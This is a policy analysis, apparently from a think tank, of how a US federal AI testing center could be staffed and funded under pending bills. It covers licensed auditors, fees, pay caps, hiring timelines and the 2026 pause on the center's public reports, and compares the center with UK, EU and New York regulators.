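Licensed auditors could take over roughly a third to a half of the work of checking frontier models. But they might not begin until two years after a law passed, and they would hire from the same small group of specialists as the center. Other agencies and contractors can lend the center knowledge and tools, but they can't make its decisions. Under the June draft, fees could pay for a much larger center. The FRONTIER Act keeps only a registration fee, which would bring in almost nothing.

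### How the auditors would work

Both bills rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that the center would license under the June draft. The FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), would have the new under secretary of commerce license them instead. The under secretary would probably depend on the center's staff.

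An applicant would submit a plan listing its benchmarks and methods, how it would get a developer to fix a problem, and how its methods would keep up with new models. The FRONTIER Act would also require applicants to submit their staff's technical qualifications. Officials would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models it assesses. Both bills define that phrase to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Officials would therefore have to decide in advance whether the proposed tests could support that judgment.

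The developer would then choose a licensed auditor, hire it, and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it would fix any problems. The auditor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes were adequate.

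The center could not fine a developer under either bill, but an auditor may refer violations to the U.S. attorney general, who could sue for penalties, and to participating state attorneys general. The June draft would also have the center's director refer matters arising from audits, a duty that the FRONTIER Act does not give the under secretary. If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, the June draft would give it seven days to refer the risk to the same attorneys general. The FRONTIER Act would give it 72 hours to notify the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

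Its main power over auditors would be to revoke their licenses. Officials would have to do so if an auditor misled them in its plan, departed materially from the plan, lost its independence or fell behind the technology, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe. The June draft makes no exception to this last rule, so an auditor could lose its license because a developer ignored its advice. The FRONTIER Act protects an auditor that found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This is fairer, but the government would have to work out who was at fault.

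The license matters more because the office that grants it would be the main check on careless auditors. Both bills would make auditors immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where a plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act would not require developers to hire auditors before any were licensed. Very large developers would have a year to hire one, starting when officials first license an auditor able to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules came out on the last permitted day, and the first license followed six months later, the first assessment could arrive as late as mid-2029.

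### How much work the center would save

If auditors tested the models, the center would not have to test every release itself, and that testing is the largest item in the workload estimates. But it would have to review auditors' license applications, inspect the auditors it licensed, and repeat some of their tests, because otherwise officials would have trouble knowing when the revocation rule applied.

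The estimate below assumes that the center spends 400 hours on each license application and 320 hours a year inspecting each auditor, and that it repeats one audit test in four, at 960 hours each. It also assumes three, six and ten applicants and two, four and six licensed auditors in the low, middle and high cases. The numbers of developers, releases and document reviews come from the earlier workload estimates.

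| Person-years per year at the center | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | 2.9 | 6.3 | 13.3 |
| Judging license applications | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Inspecting licensed auditors | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Repeating one audit test in four | 1.8 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Testing models from developers without a licensed auditor | 0 | 0 | 14.4 |
| Total with auditors | 5.9 | 14.0 | 38.6 |
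| Total if the center tested every release itself | 10.1 | 27.9 | 56.5 |

In the middle case, the center would need half as many specialists. In the high case, the reduction is smaller because the FRONTIER Act requires only very large developers to hire licensed auditors. The other four developers would release 24 models a year, which the center could test itself or leave untested.

Even this estimate of the savings is probably too high. The auditors would mainly assess a developer's framework, governance and safeguards, and neither bill requires them to test each new model before release. If six developers each released a model every two months, they would release 36 models a year but might receive only 12 assessments, two each. Auditors could therefore miss most releases, unless they learned something that required a supplemental report.

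Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding or follow up on an incident. This would get them more testing without doing it themselves, and the developer would presumably pay for it. A small center could use this power often, as long as it had staff who could tell which findings looked doubtful.

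### Whether enough auditors exist, and who would pay them

No one seems to have published a count of the organizations qualified to audit a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress, to report each year on how many licensed auditors there are, how much work they can take on and what keeps others out.

The best available evidence suggests that few auditors are qualified to test frontier models. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that no institution, public or private, has evaluated these models at scale. They expect the scarcest resource to be people who can test them in a scientifically valid way, most of whom now work in the private sector. Tabassi was the center's first chief technology officer.

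In the middle case, testing every release would take only about 22 full-time testers, or three to four for each developer. But if auditors did the testing, the country would need about 36 specialists, 22 at the auditors and 14 at the center, compared with 28 if the center did everything. The auditors could also offer private salaries, so some of them might hire staff from the center.

The independence requirement would shrink the pool further, since the people who know frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them. Neither bill defines "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", so the licensing rules would have to. A strict definition might leave too few auditors, while a loose one might allow organizations that depend on the developers for money or access to be licensed. If only two or three auditors existed, officials would hesitate to revoke a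 license because the auditor's clients might have no other auditor to hire.

Developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Nguyen and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to credit ratings, which bond issuers pay for, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose the client. Neither bill makes developers change auditors after a few years. The FRONTIER Act bans payment that depends on the result of its separate yearly compliance audit, which does not need a licensed auditor. It has no such ban for the licensed auditors' assessments, but officials could add one through their conflict-of-interest rules.

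In September, OpenAI endorsed the plan for mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The cost of an audit would hardly matter to a company that meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The June draft could put more pressure on smaller companies, since it would require a licensed auditor once a company reaches $500 million in yearly revenue.

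Better pay rules would also not ensure that auditors have the records they need. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill's record-keeping clause for assessments covers reports and their supporting materials, but it does not require developers to record, when they make the decision, why they trained or released a model despite a warning. An auditor who arrived months later would have to rely on whatever the company had chosen to keep.

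### What other agencies can lend

The center already borrows expertise from other agencies through TRAINS, a task force it chairs. This division of labor makes sense because the center's staff know how to test a model, while people at other agencies know which steps in building a weapon are hard. The Energy Department's national laboratories design nuclear weapons and have some of the government's most powerful computers. A small office could not reproduce these resources and does not need to, since it can work with the agencies that have them.

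However, the help is discretionary. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the task force or require any other department to assist the under secretary. The House of Representatives text of the June draft would have the center's director consult the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on its evaluations, but this clause would not oblige them to provide staff or computing time. The clause also appears to contain a drafting error, since the paragraph it cites concerns international standards, not evaluations.

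Other agencies can also take over some of the center's work. The NSA, for example, helps run the voluntary scheme for early access to cyber-capable models. If the NSA tests a model's hacking ability thoroughly and shares the results, the center doesn't need to repeat the test.

Secrecy would make those results less useful. If a developer challenged an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act at a hearing, the commerce secretary would have to give the developer "all information" on which the order relied. The bill allows a classified annex in reports to Congress but makes no similar exception for the hearing. An intelligence agency might therefore refuse to let the secretary use its evidence, particularly if the evidence would reveal how the agency obtained it. The center would then have to demonstrate the danger again with tests it could show the developer.

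In their commentary, Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, and co-authors suggest settling such matters before the first classified finding. A small group with security clearances would help make the tests realistic but would not write them. Results would come in three versions: a public rating, a confidential report for the developer and a classified account of the dangerous capability.

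### What a contractor can do

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October 2026, shows how much testing work a company can do for the center. Experts chose its 600 questions, which cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Many are questions that a legitimate chemist might ask but whose answers could also help someone make a weapon. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, and has already used them to test about 30 frontier models.

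FedScoop reported that models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best models about two-thirds. Scale's researchers also found that models usually answered a question even when they recognized it as potentially dangerous.

This is useful, and Scale did much of the work. Once the benchmark exists, running it on another model should take far less than the 960 hours assumed for a full round of tests. Scale worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment to its partner but not money, so Scale presumably paid its own costs.

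But a score of 67 percent does not show whether a model is safe to release. Someone has to decide which questions matter most, how much the answers could help a beginner, and what score should cause concern. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government "has to be the one" to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. Scale also builds tests for private companies, so it would have a conflict of interest if it judged its own customers' models.

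The project was also slow, with the first benchmark appearing 20 months after the center and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025. Fenkell said the company could "easily" repeat the work in other fields, and later benchmarks may well come faster. But the government would have to choose the fields and supply people to work with Scale on each one.

The center would still do some work itself no matter how much help it had. Its officials would have to license auditors, set minimum requirements for frameworks, review incident reports and settle disputes over redactions. Chinese developers that don't sell to Americans would never hire an American-licensed auditor, so the center would have to keep testing their models. It would also need enough of its own testers to catch bad audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against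 accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, and the same caution applies to an auditor's approval.

### Whether fees could pay for it

The June draft would have let the center charge for nearly everything it does. The sponsors replaced that clause with a much narrower one in the FRONTIER Act.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Licensed auditors and large developers | Large developers |
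| What the fees may cover | The center's listed duties, the disclosure system and the auditing system | Running the register of large developers |
| Limit | No more than cost | Enough to offset the expense |
| How officials set the amount | By public rule, after comments | Not specified |
| Spending without an appropriation | Yes, in any year | No provision |

A filing check of the six registration statements in the middle case would take 24 hours. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $454,000 per employee, that would cost about $6,800, or a little over $1,100 per company. Even if a secure website and a published list made the register ten times as expensive, the fees would not pay for one employee. The bill does not let the under secretary keep the fees, so under the usual federal rule they would go to the Treasury's general fund. The bill includes no fee for licensing auditors, which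 is probably the largest new job it creates.

The June draft's fees could in principle cover the center's whole budget. With six large developers, each would pay about $1.8 million a year to cover the current budget of $11.0 million, or about $16.7 million to cover a budget of $100 million. The larger amount is about half a percent of what a very large developer, as defined in the FRONTIER Act, spends on AI development in an average year. The same companies would also bear most of the fees charged to auditors, because auditors would pass the cost on to their clients.

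Fee income would be steadier than the center's appropriations. It would go into a separate account that the director could spend from in any year, so the center could probably hire people and sign computing contracts during a stopgap, and perhaps keep working through a shutdown. But the clause lets the center recover costs it has "incurred", which suggests that it would need other money to start. If the fee rule took a year to write, the center would have only about two years of fee income before its mandate expired.

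Appropriators might also cut the center's regular funding once fees came in, to free up money for other programs. The fees would then replace public money instead of adding to it.

The main objection to fees is that a regulator comes to depend on the companies that pay it. This is a reasonable worry with only six payers. One company could delay a sixth of the center's fee income by challenging its bill, and all six would have a strong interest in how Congress rewrote the clause three years later. Developers might also argue that they should not have to pay for evaluations of Chinese models or for the center's list of high-priority occupations for AI training.

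Still, a company has less influence over a regulator it must pay than over an auditor it hires. A developer can replace its auditor, but it can't choose another regulator or withhold the fee because it dislikes a report. An agency funded by appropriations depends on Congress and the White House, which the same companies lobby. A sensible compromise would use fees for licensing and testing, whose costs rise with the number of developers and releases, and appropriations for writing the rules. Neither bill divides the money this way.

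### An industry body

Another proposal would give most of the work to a single industry-funded organization. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

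A week later, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described growing support for the idea. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from its first day.

The White House has moved closer to Hassabis's position than to Amodei's. In late September, six developers signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "police yourselves". Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The force's plan left the director of national intelligence to decide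 on a self-regulatory organization (Daws). Hassabis had wanted such a body within months, but it still needed approval.

Unlike the center, such a body could pay testers industry salaries and start without waiting for Congress to pass a budget. Developers might also trust it with unreleased models more than they would trust several competing auditors.

An industry body would share the auditors' weaknesses, and some would be worse. The companies would pay for it and, unlike the center's fee payers, would probably help to govern it. FINRA addresses this by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry members, though Nguyen and colleagues note that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. As long as participation was voluntary, a developer could also leave after a bad result. If officials licensed several auditors, they could revoke one license and send that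 auditor's clients to the others, but they would have no replacement for a single industry body that failed.

FINRA also has a strong supervisor in the SEC, which has thousands of employees, can write binding rules and can punish brokers itself. An AI version of FINRA would need a government office able to read its findings critically and overrule it. If the center supervised it, the center's roughly 30 employees would have one organization to watch instead of several, but they would still need to repeat some of the organization's tests. If the intelligence director supervised it instead, much of the supervision would probably be secret.

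Nguyen and colleagues would divide the functions that Hassabis would combine. They would use money from outside the industry to define what counts as safe and tested. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions such as RAND would run the evaluations. The center could reasonably write the definitions, which is close to what NIST has always done. Congress would have to fund that work with appropriations, because Nguyen and colleagues would not let developers' fees pay for it.

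## Whether more money would fix hiring and independence

With ten times its present budget, the center could hire about 190 more people and buy the computing power they would need, but finding, clearing and training them would take around three years. It still could not match what AI companies pay. A larger budget also would not settle who decides what the center may publish. In June 2026 the Trump administration told it to pause its public reports on AI models for reasons unrelated to cost.

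### Pay and the cap on experts

The research post that the center advertised in December 2025 paid at most $195,200, that year's ceiling for most federal employees. The ceiling rose 1 percent in January 2026, to about $197,000. AI companies pay far more. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, on top of salaries, according to a Wall Street Journal report on figures the company had shown investors. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival look reckless, and only a few star researchers could have received such offers. Still, one such bonus would equal the annual budget that Obernolte wants for the center.

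Kratsios told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts the center needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted an organization that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods of public service before they return to industry, and did not propose to match private-sector pay.

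Congress has already given NIST a way around the ceiling by letting it hire critical technical experts outside the normal civil service rules on hiring and pay. But the agency may hire only 15 of them, and the center has to share those places with the rest of NIST. The power also seems to expire. In February 2026, Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) introduced *S. 3952*, which would extend it through 2035, according to a summary on congress.wiki.

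The June draft of the Great American AI Act would remove the cap and let the Commerce Department pay the center's specialists up to the vice president's salary, about $290,000. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the text of H.R. 9363 before the science committee amended it, has the same pay ceiling but allows "not more than 15 personnel" under its hiring subsection. Because that subsection also contains the commerce secretary's general power to appoint the center's staff, the limit, read literally, could cover all of them and halve the center's present workforce. The limit is almost certainly meant only for the highly paid experts, but the wording needs fixing.

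Obernolte withdrew the amendment on the cap in committee. It would have let the center hire enough technical experts "to complete its obligations and mission", according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*. Transformer reported that a procedural rule had kept the bill from authorizing more than $20 million. That could explain why he also gave up his $100 million amendment, but the amendment on experts did not specify an amount.

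The cap would matter more as the center grew. At $20 million a year the center could afford about 44 people, roughly 40 of them technical, and 15 better-paid experts would be more than a third of the technical staff. At $100 million it could have nearly 200 technical staff, and the same 15 would be about 8 percent of them.

Removing the cap would also use up some of the new money. If every employee earned $290,000 instead of $195,200, the $100 million would support roughly 150 to 180 people instead of 220, depending on how much overhead rose with salaries. Even at $290,000, a center expert's salary would be about a fifth of the average OpenAI employee's 2025 stock award. The higher pay would probably help most in hiring chemists, biologists and security engineers, many of whom work for universities or contractors that also cannot match OpenAI's pay. To recruit people who build frontier models,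 the center would have to rely on the appeal of the work.

### How long a tenfold increase would take

The best hint of how fast the center hires is one researcher, whose staff page went up more than five months after the closing date of the vacancy she may have filled. Many recruits would also need a security clearance. That need has grown since Trump's order of 2 June, which told three agencies to build "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models, as Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, noted in a letter (Budd, 2026). H.R. 9363 would also have the center run classified evaluations.

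The estimate below is for one recruit and is based on assumed times. A recruit who already holds a clearance could skip much of the third step.

| Step | Quick case (months) | Slow case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Write, post and close the vacancy | 1 | 2 |
| Choose someone and bring them in | 3 | 6 |
| Clear them for classified work | 2 | 9 |
| Train them on the center's tests | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 21 |

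If Congress provided the money on 1 April 2027, the first recruits would be ready for classified testing between December 2027 and January 2029. They could start unclassified work sooner.

The center could not hire everyone at once, because its current staff would have to interview and train the new hires while still testing models. If it doubled in size every year, which is fast for such specialized work, it would grow from 30 people to 220 in just under three years. Tripling every year would take about 22 months, and growing by half each year would take almost five years. These figures are for net growth, so the center would also have to replace anyone who left.

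The center's mandate under the June draft would also last three years, so the center would reach its intended size about when its mandate ran out. H.R. 9363 would last five years, which would leave more time to use the staff.

The center therefore could not spend most of a sudden $100 million right away. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $454,000 per employee, a center that doubled in its first year would cost about $20 million that year and about $39 million the next. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 would roughly cover the first year of that growth but would be too small after that. An appropriation that rose each year, or one that the center could spend over several years, would suit it better.

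Some of the money might go toward repaying a loan. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, offered and then withdrew an amendment on the "reimbursement of loans", a phrase that may refer to the $10 million the center received from the Technology Modernization Fund. If NIST had to repay that sum from the center's budget, it would take as much as a full year of the center's current appropriation.

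Kratsios's tours of duty would make recruiting easier, but the center would have to recruit constantly. With two-year tours, a center of 220 people would lose about 110 every year. After arriving, a new employee would need four months to get a clearance and training in the quick case, leaving 20 months of full work, or 13 months in the slow case, leaving 11. Rotating in cleared staff from other agencies would help. H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report to Congress on the center's talent gaps, with any recommendations on such rotations.

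### What stopped in June 2026 and what did not

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to a summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026). Concern was growing at the time that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. According to the Journal, the center would probably keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

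There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker choose a model and a method. But the center could leave out such details and still publish how well a model's safeguards held up.

Whatever the instruction covered, the center was publishing again within six weeks. On 17 July it released a summary of its tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable model of its kind at release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long and dated 8 July, so publication took only nine days.

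The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. It included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.3.

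All three models are Chinese. The center's published work covers American models only for comparison, and much of the text on Kimi K3 gives averages for the leading American models without naming them. The most recent test of a specific model before its release on NIST's list of the center's announcements was done jointly with the UK institute, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. So the center was publishing little about individual American models even before June. The pause mattered mainly because it prevented reports the center might have issued as those models became more dangerous.

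| Work | After 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing American models | Continued, with results in confidence |
| Public reports devoted to American models | None on NIST's list |
| Public reports on Chinese models | Continued: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Public results on Chinese propaganda and censorship | Stopped, according to Khanna |
| Guidance for developers and testers | Continued: incident practices and a draft on uplift |

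On 8 November, the Associated Press wrote in a story on ABC News that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because the center had issued three model assessments since June. Later in the story, the AP more narrowly described what Congress had asked about as reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. On 24 November, NIST opened the draft guidance on uplift for public comment. The draft covers how to measure uplift but does not include measurements for any particular American model.

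Outsiders therefore have little idea what the center finds when it tests American models. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the center. The center may have found nothing, or it may have reported its findings privately without public credit. Readers can't tell which, so they can't judge how well the center does its most important work.

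### The questions from Congress

Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, although the AP dated Congress's questions to August. He supported the administration's security goals and the NSA's role, but asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open results help other researchers and keep American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He expected the NSA and the center to be more useful to industry if they worked together.

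In August, a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York asked the White House to explain how it assessed frontier models and what its policy was on limiting access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). They apparently did so in the letter of 3 August on access to AI models (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross. The senators did not address it to the head of the center or of NIST, which suggests they thought others were making the decisions.

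Ten days later Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the block on the center's reports and the removal of documents about its testing agreements. Transformer had reported that the Commerce Department took down a section of its website on the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft in May without explanation. Khanna also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models while the center had no permanent director.

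The administration appears to have dropped one of its own goals for the center. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the center to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited reports that the center no longer published such results, and asked whether it would still run the tests. The key findings on GLM-5.2 fit Khanna's complaint, since they cover the model's abilities, safeguards and security but not censorship.

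### Reporting to the White House

Lutnick had involved the White House in running the center before the dispute over its reports. Reuters, summarizing a story in The Information, reported on 12 October that about six months earlier he had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center with him. The story also said the administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to the people who make AI decisions.

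The request to report informally to a White House office, which two former officials described to the AP in November, was probably part of the same plan. The AP did not name the office and described the conversations as ongoing. If all three officials moved, the center would lose about a tenth of its staff and a larger share of its leaders while it had only an acting director.

Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted, though there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. Muting is a more immediate worry, because Cairncross, one of the officials behind the June pause, would now supervise some of the people who write the reports.

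His office has also kept other testing documents secret. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that the process could influence how companies develop AI even though many of its details remained confidential. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office still declined to produce key documents after the agreement.

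Supporters of closer ties expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. Prominence might matter because independence alone doesn't ensure that officials listen to the center. This year the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall, then the center's director, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But the decision to impose the controls came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the center's tests seem to have had little influence on it.

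The case that closer ties would bring more money is weaker so far. Kratsios supported more resources in July, and he would be a useful ally because his office advises the president. But the request for $28 million went to Congress no later than April, around the time of Lutnick's invitation, so closer ties probably did not produce it. The center is not among the priorities that reporters have identified in the White House's list of exceptions for the next stopgap. It would give up some independence now for money it may never receive.

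The test of the critics' view will be what happens when the center's findings embarrass someone important. A tough report on a Chinese model is weak evidence that the center's staff can still speak freely, because the administration wants such reports. It would be much better evidence if the center publicly reported that a leading American model's safeguards had failed, or advised against a release that the White House favored.

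Congress could give the center prominence that doesn't depend on informal ties, at almost no cost. Under the U.S. House text of H.R. 9363, the director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The bill protects independence less well. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, and the commerce secretary would appoint the director without a fixed term or any limit on dismissal. The bill would also bar the center from publishing information provided by developers unless they consent. If that covered test results from models the developers supplied, companies could block the reports that the public most needs.

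The pause may also make hiring harder. AI researchers build their reputations partly on published work, and someone considering a large pay cut to test models for the public may hesitate if the public never sees the results. Higher salaries would offset some of this, but the center cannot pay enough to offset all of it.

### What a developer has to show

Staff without a right to information can review only what a developer gives them. H.R. 9363 would keep testing voluntary and give the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". A company could provide a version with its safeguards on and withhold the one without them, or share a summary of its own tests but not the failed runs, and the center could not compel it to provide more. Access affected what could be tested in the Kimi K3 assessment. UK AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with system-level safeguards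 switched off, to measure everything the models could do, but ran only a selective set of cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how its developer was hosting it. The FRONTIER Act would entitle officials to some documents, including unredacted frameworks, but not to test a model. A center with 220 people would review the material it received faster and more expertly, but would still not know what was missing.

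### Which limits money would remove

| Limit | What $100 million a year would do | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power | Remove the limit quickly, through contracts | Nothing |
| Too few testers | Remove most of it in about three years | Steady funding and a mandate that lasts |
| Salaries far below those at AI companies | Narrow the gap for some experts | Lifting the cap of 15; the largest companies would still pay far more |
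| Little influence on White House decisions | Perhaps help, by producing better evidence | A legal right to take part |
| Officials can stop the center's reports | Nothing | A duty to publish and limits on dismissing the director |
| Developers choose what to share | Nothing | A right to models and records |

The legal changes in the last three rows would cost little, and Congress could make them while the center still had $10 million a year. The order matters because a center that grew first would spend three years hiring people whose reports officials could still hold back. If Congress first gave it a duty to publish and a right to information, the same money would achieve more, since researchers would have a better reason to join and testers would have more to test. But each of these changes would take power away from the White House or the developers, so Congress may find it easier to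 agree on the money.

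## What budget each level of oversight would need

Checking that developers' documents are complete would cost an estimated $1 million to $4 million a year. Judging whether the documents are adequate would cost about $4 million to $13 million, and testing the models as well would cost about $12 million to $72 million. These costs would be on top of the center's present work, which costs about $10 million. The middle estimate for testing is $30.5 million, slightly more than the administration has requested for the whole center.

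### Four offices to compare with

| Office | Yearly budget | Staff | Main work | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The center | $10 million to $11 million | About 30 (estimate) | Tests models, writes guidelines | None over developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff | Tests models, does research | None; relies on agreements |
| EU AI Office, two enforcement units | About $32 million for staff (estimate) | 71, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027 | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI | Can demand information and access to models, and fine companies |
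| New York's DIGIT office | Whatever the work costs; large developers pay | First full-time employee hired in September 2026 | Registers developers, receives safety reports | Writes rules; the state attorney general sues |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A little under $1 billion | About 2,800 | Licenses and inspects reactors and users of radioactive material | Can refuse or suspend a license |

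The closest match is the UK's AI Security Institute, a research organization inside the science department (DSIT) that does the same kind of testing as the center and sometimes works with it. The Associated Press story on ABC News put the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the institute's budget, which implies about $80 million. DSIT reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had agreements with the major developers, employed more than 100 technical staff, and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

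Thirty models since late 2023 is a little over 12 a year, about the number of releases in the low case of the workload estimate. At $80 million a year, that would be more than $6 million per model. This figure is misleading because the institute was smaller in its early years and does much more than test new models. It studies risks, gives grants to outside researchers and maintains Inspect, a software platform that other testers also use. But some of that research keeps its tests up to date, and a center that only ran tests would have to get its methods elsewhere, so an estimate based only on testers' hours could be too low.

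The EU AI Office has powers that the center lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, said requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory on that date. Virkkunen also said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit.

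The center should be compared with only the staff who enforce the rules, not the office's total of 140. The European Commission lists six units in the office, including ones for robotics and health. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $454,000 per employee, 71 people would cost about $32 million, although European salaries may be lower.

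The count of 71 includes a unit that deals with regulation and compliance in general, including subjects far from catastrophic risk, such as copyright and the labeling of deepfakes. It leaves out the panel of 60 independent experts that supports the office, the help it gets from the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the national authorities that supervise many other AI systems. Pour Demain, a think tank, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. At the same cost per person, 160 people would cost about $73 million.

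Funded posts can also stay empty. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff but still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser.

New York's new office is a better guide to the two cheaper levels of oversight. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The law gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), got its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, almost six months later. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first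 full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

Like the federal bills, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires officials to read very little. DIGIT must review developers' reports of critical safety incidents and may review reports from the public. Large developers send it a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and renew a disclosure statement at least every two years. They post their frameworks on their own websites but do not have to send them to DIGIT unless it writes a rule requiring that. The law also defines incidents more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury, so DIGIT will probably receive fewer reports than a federal office would.

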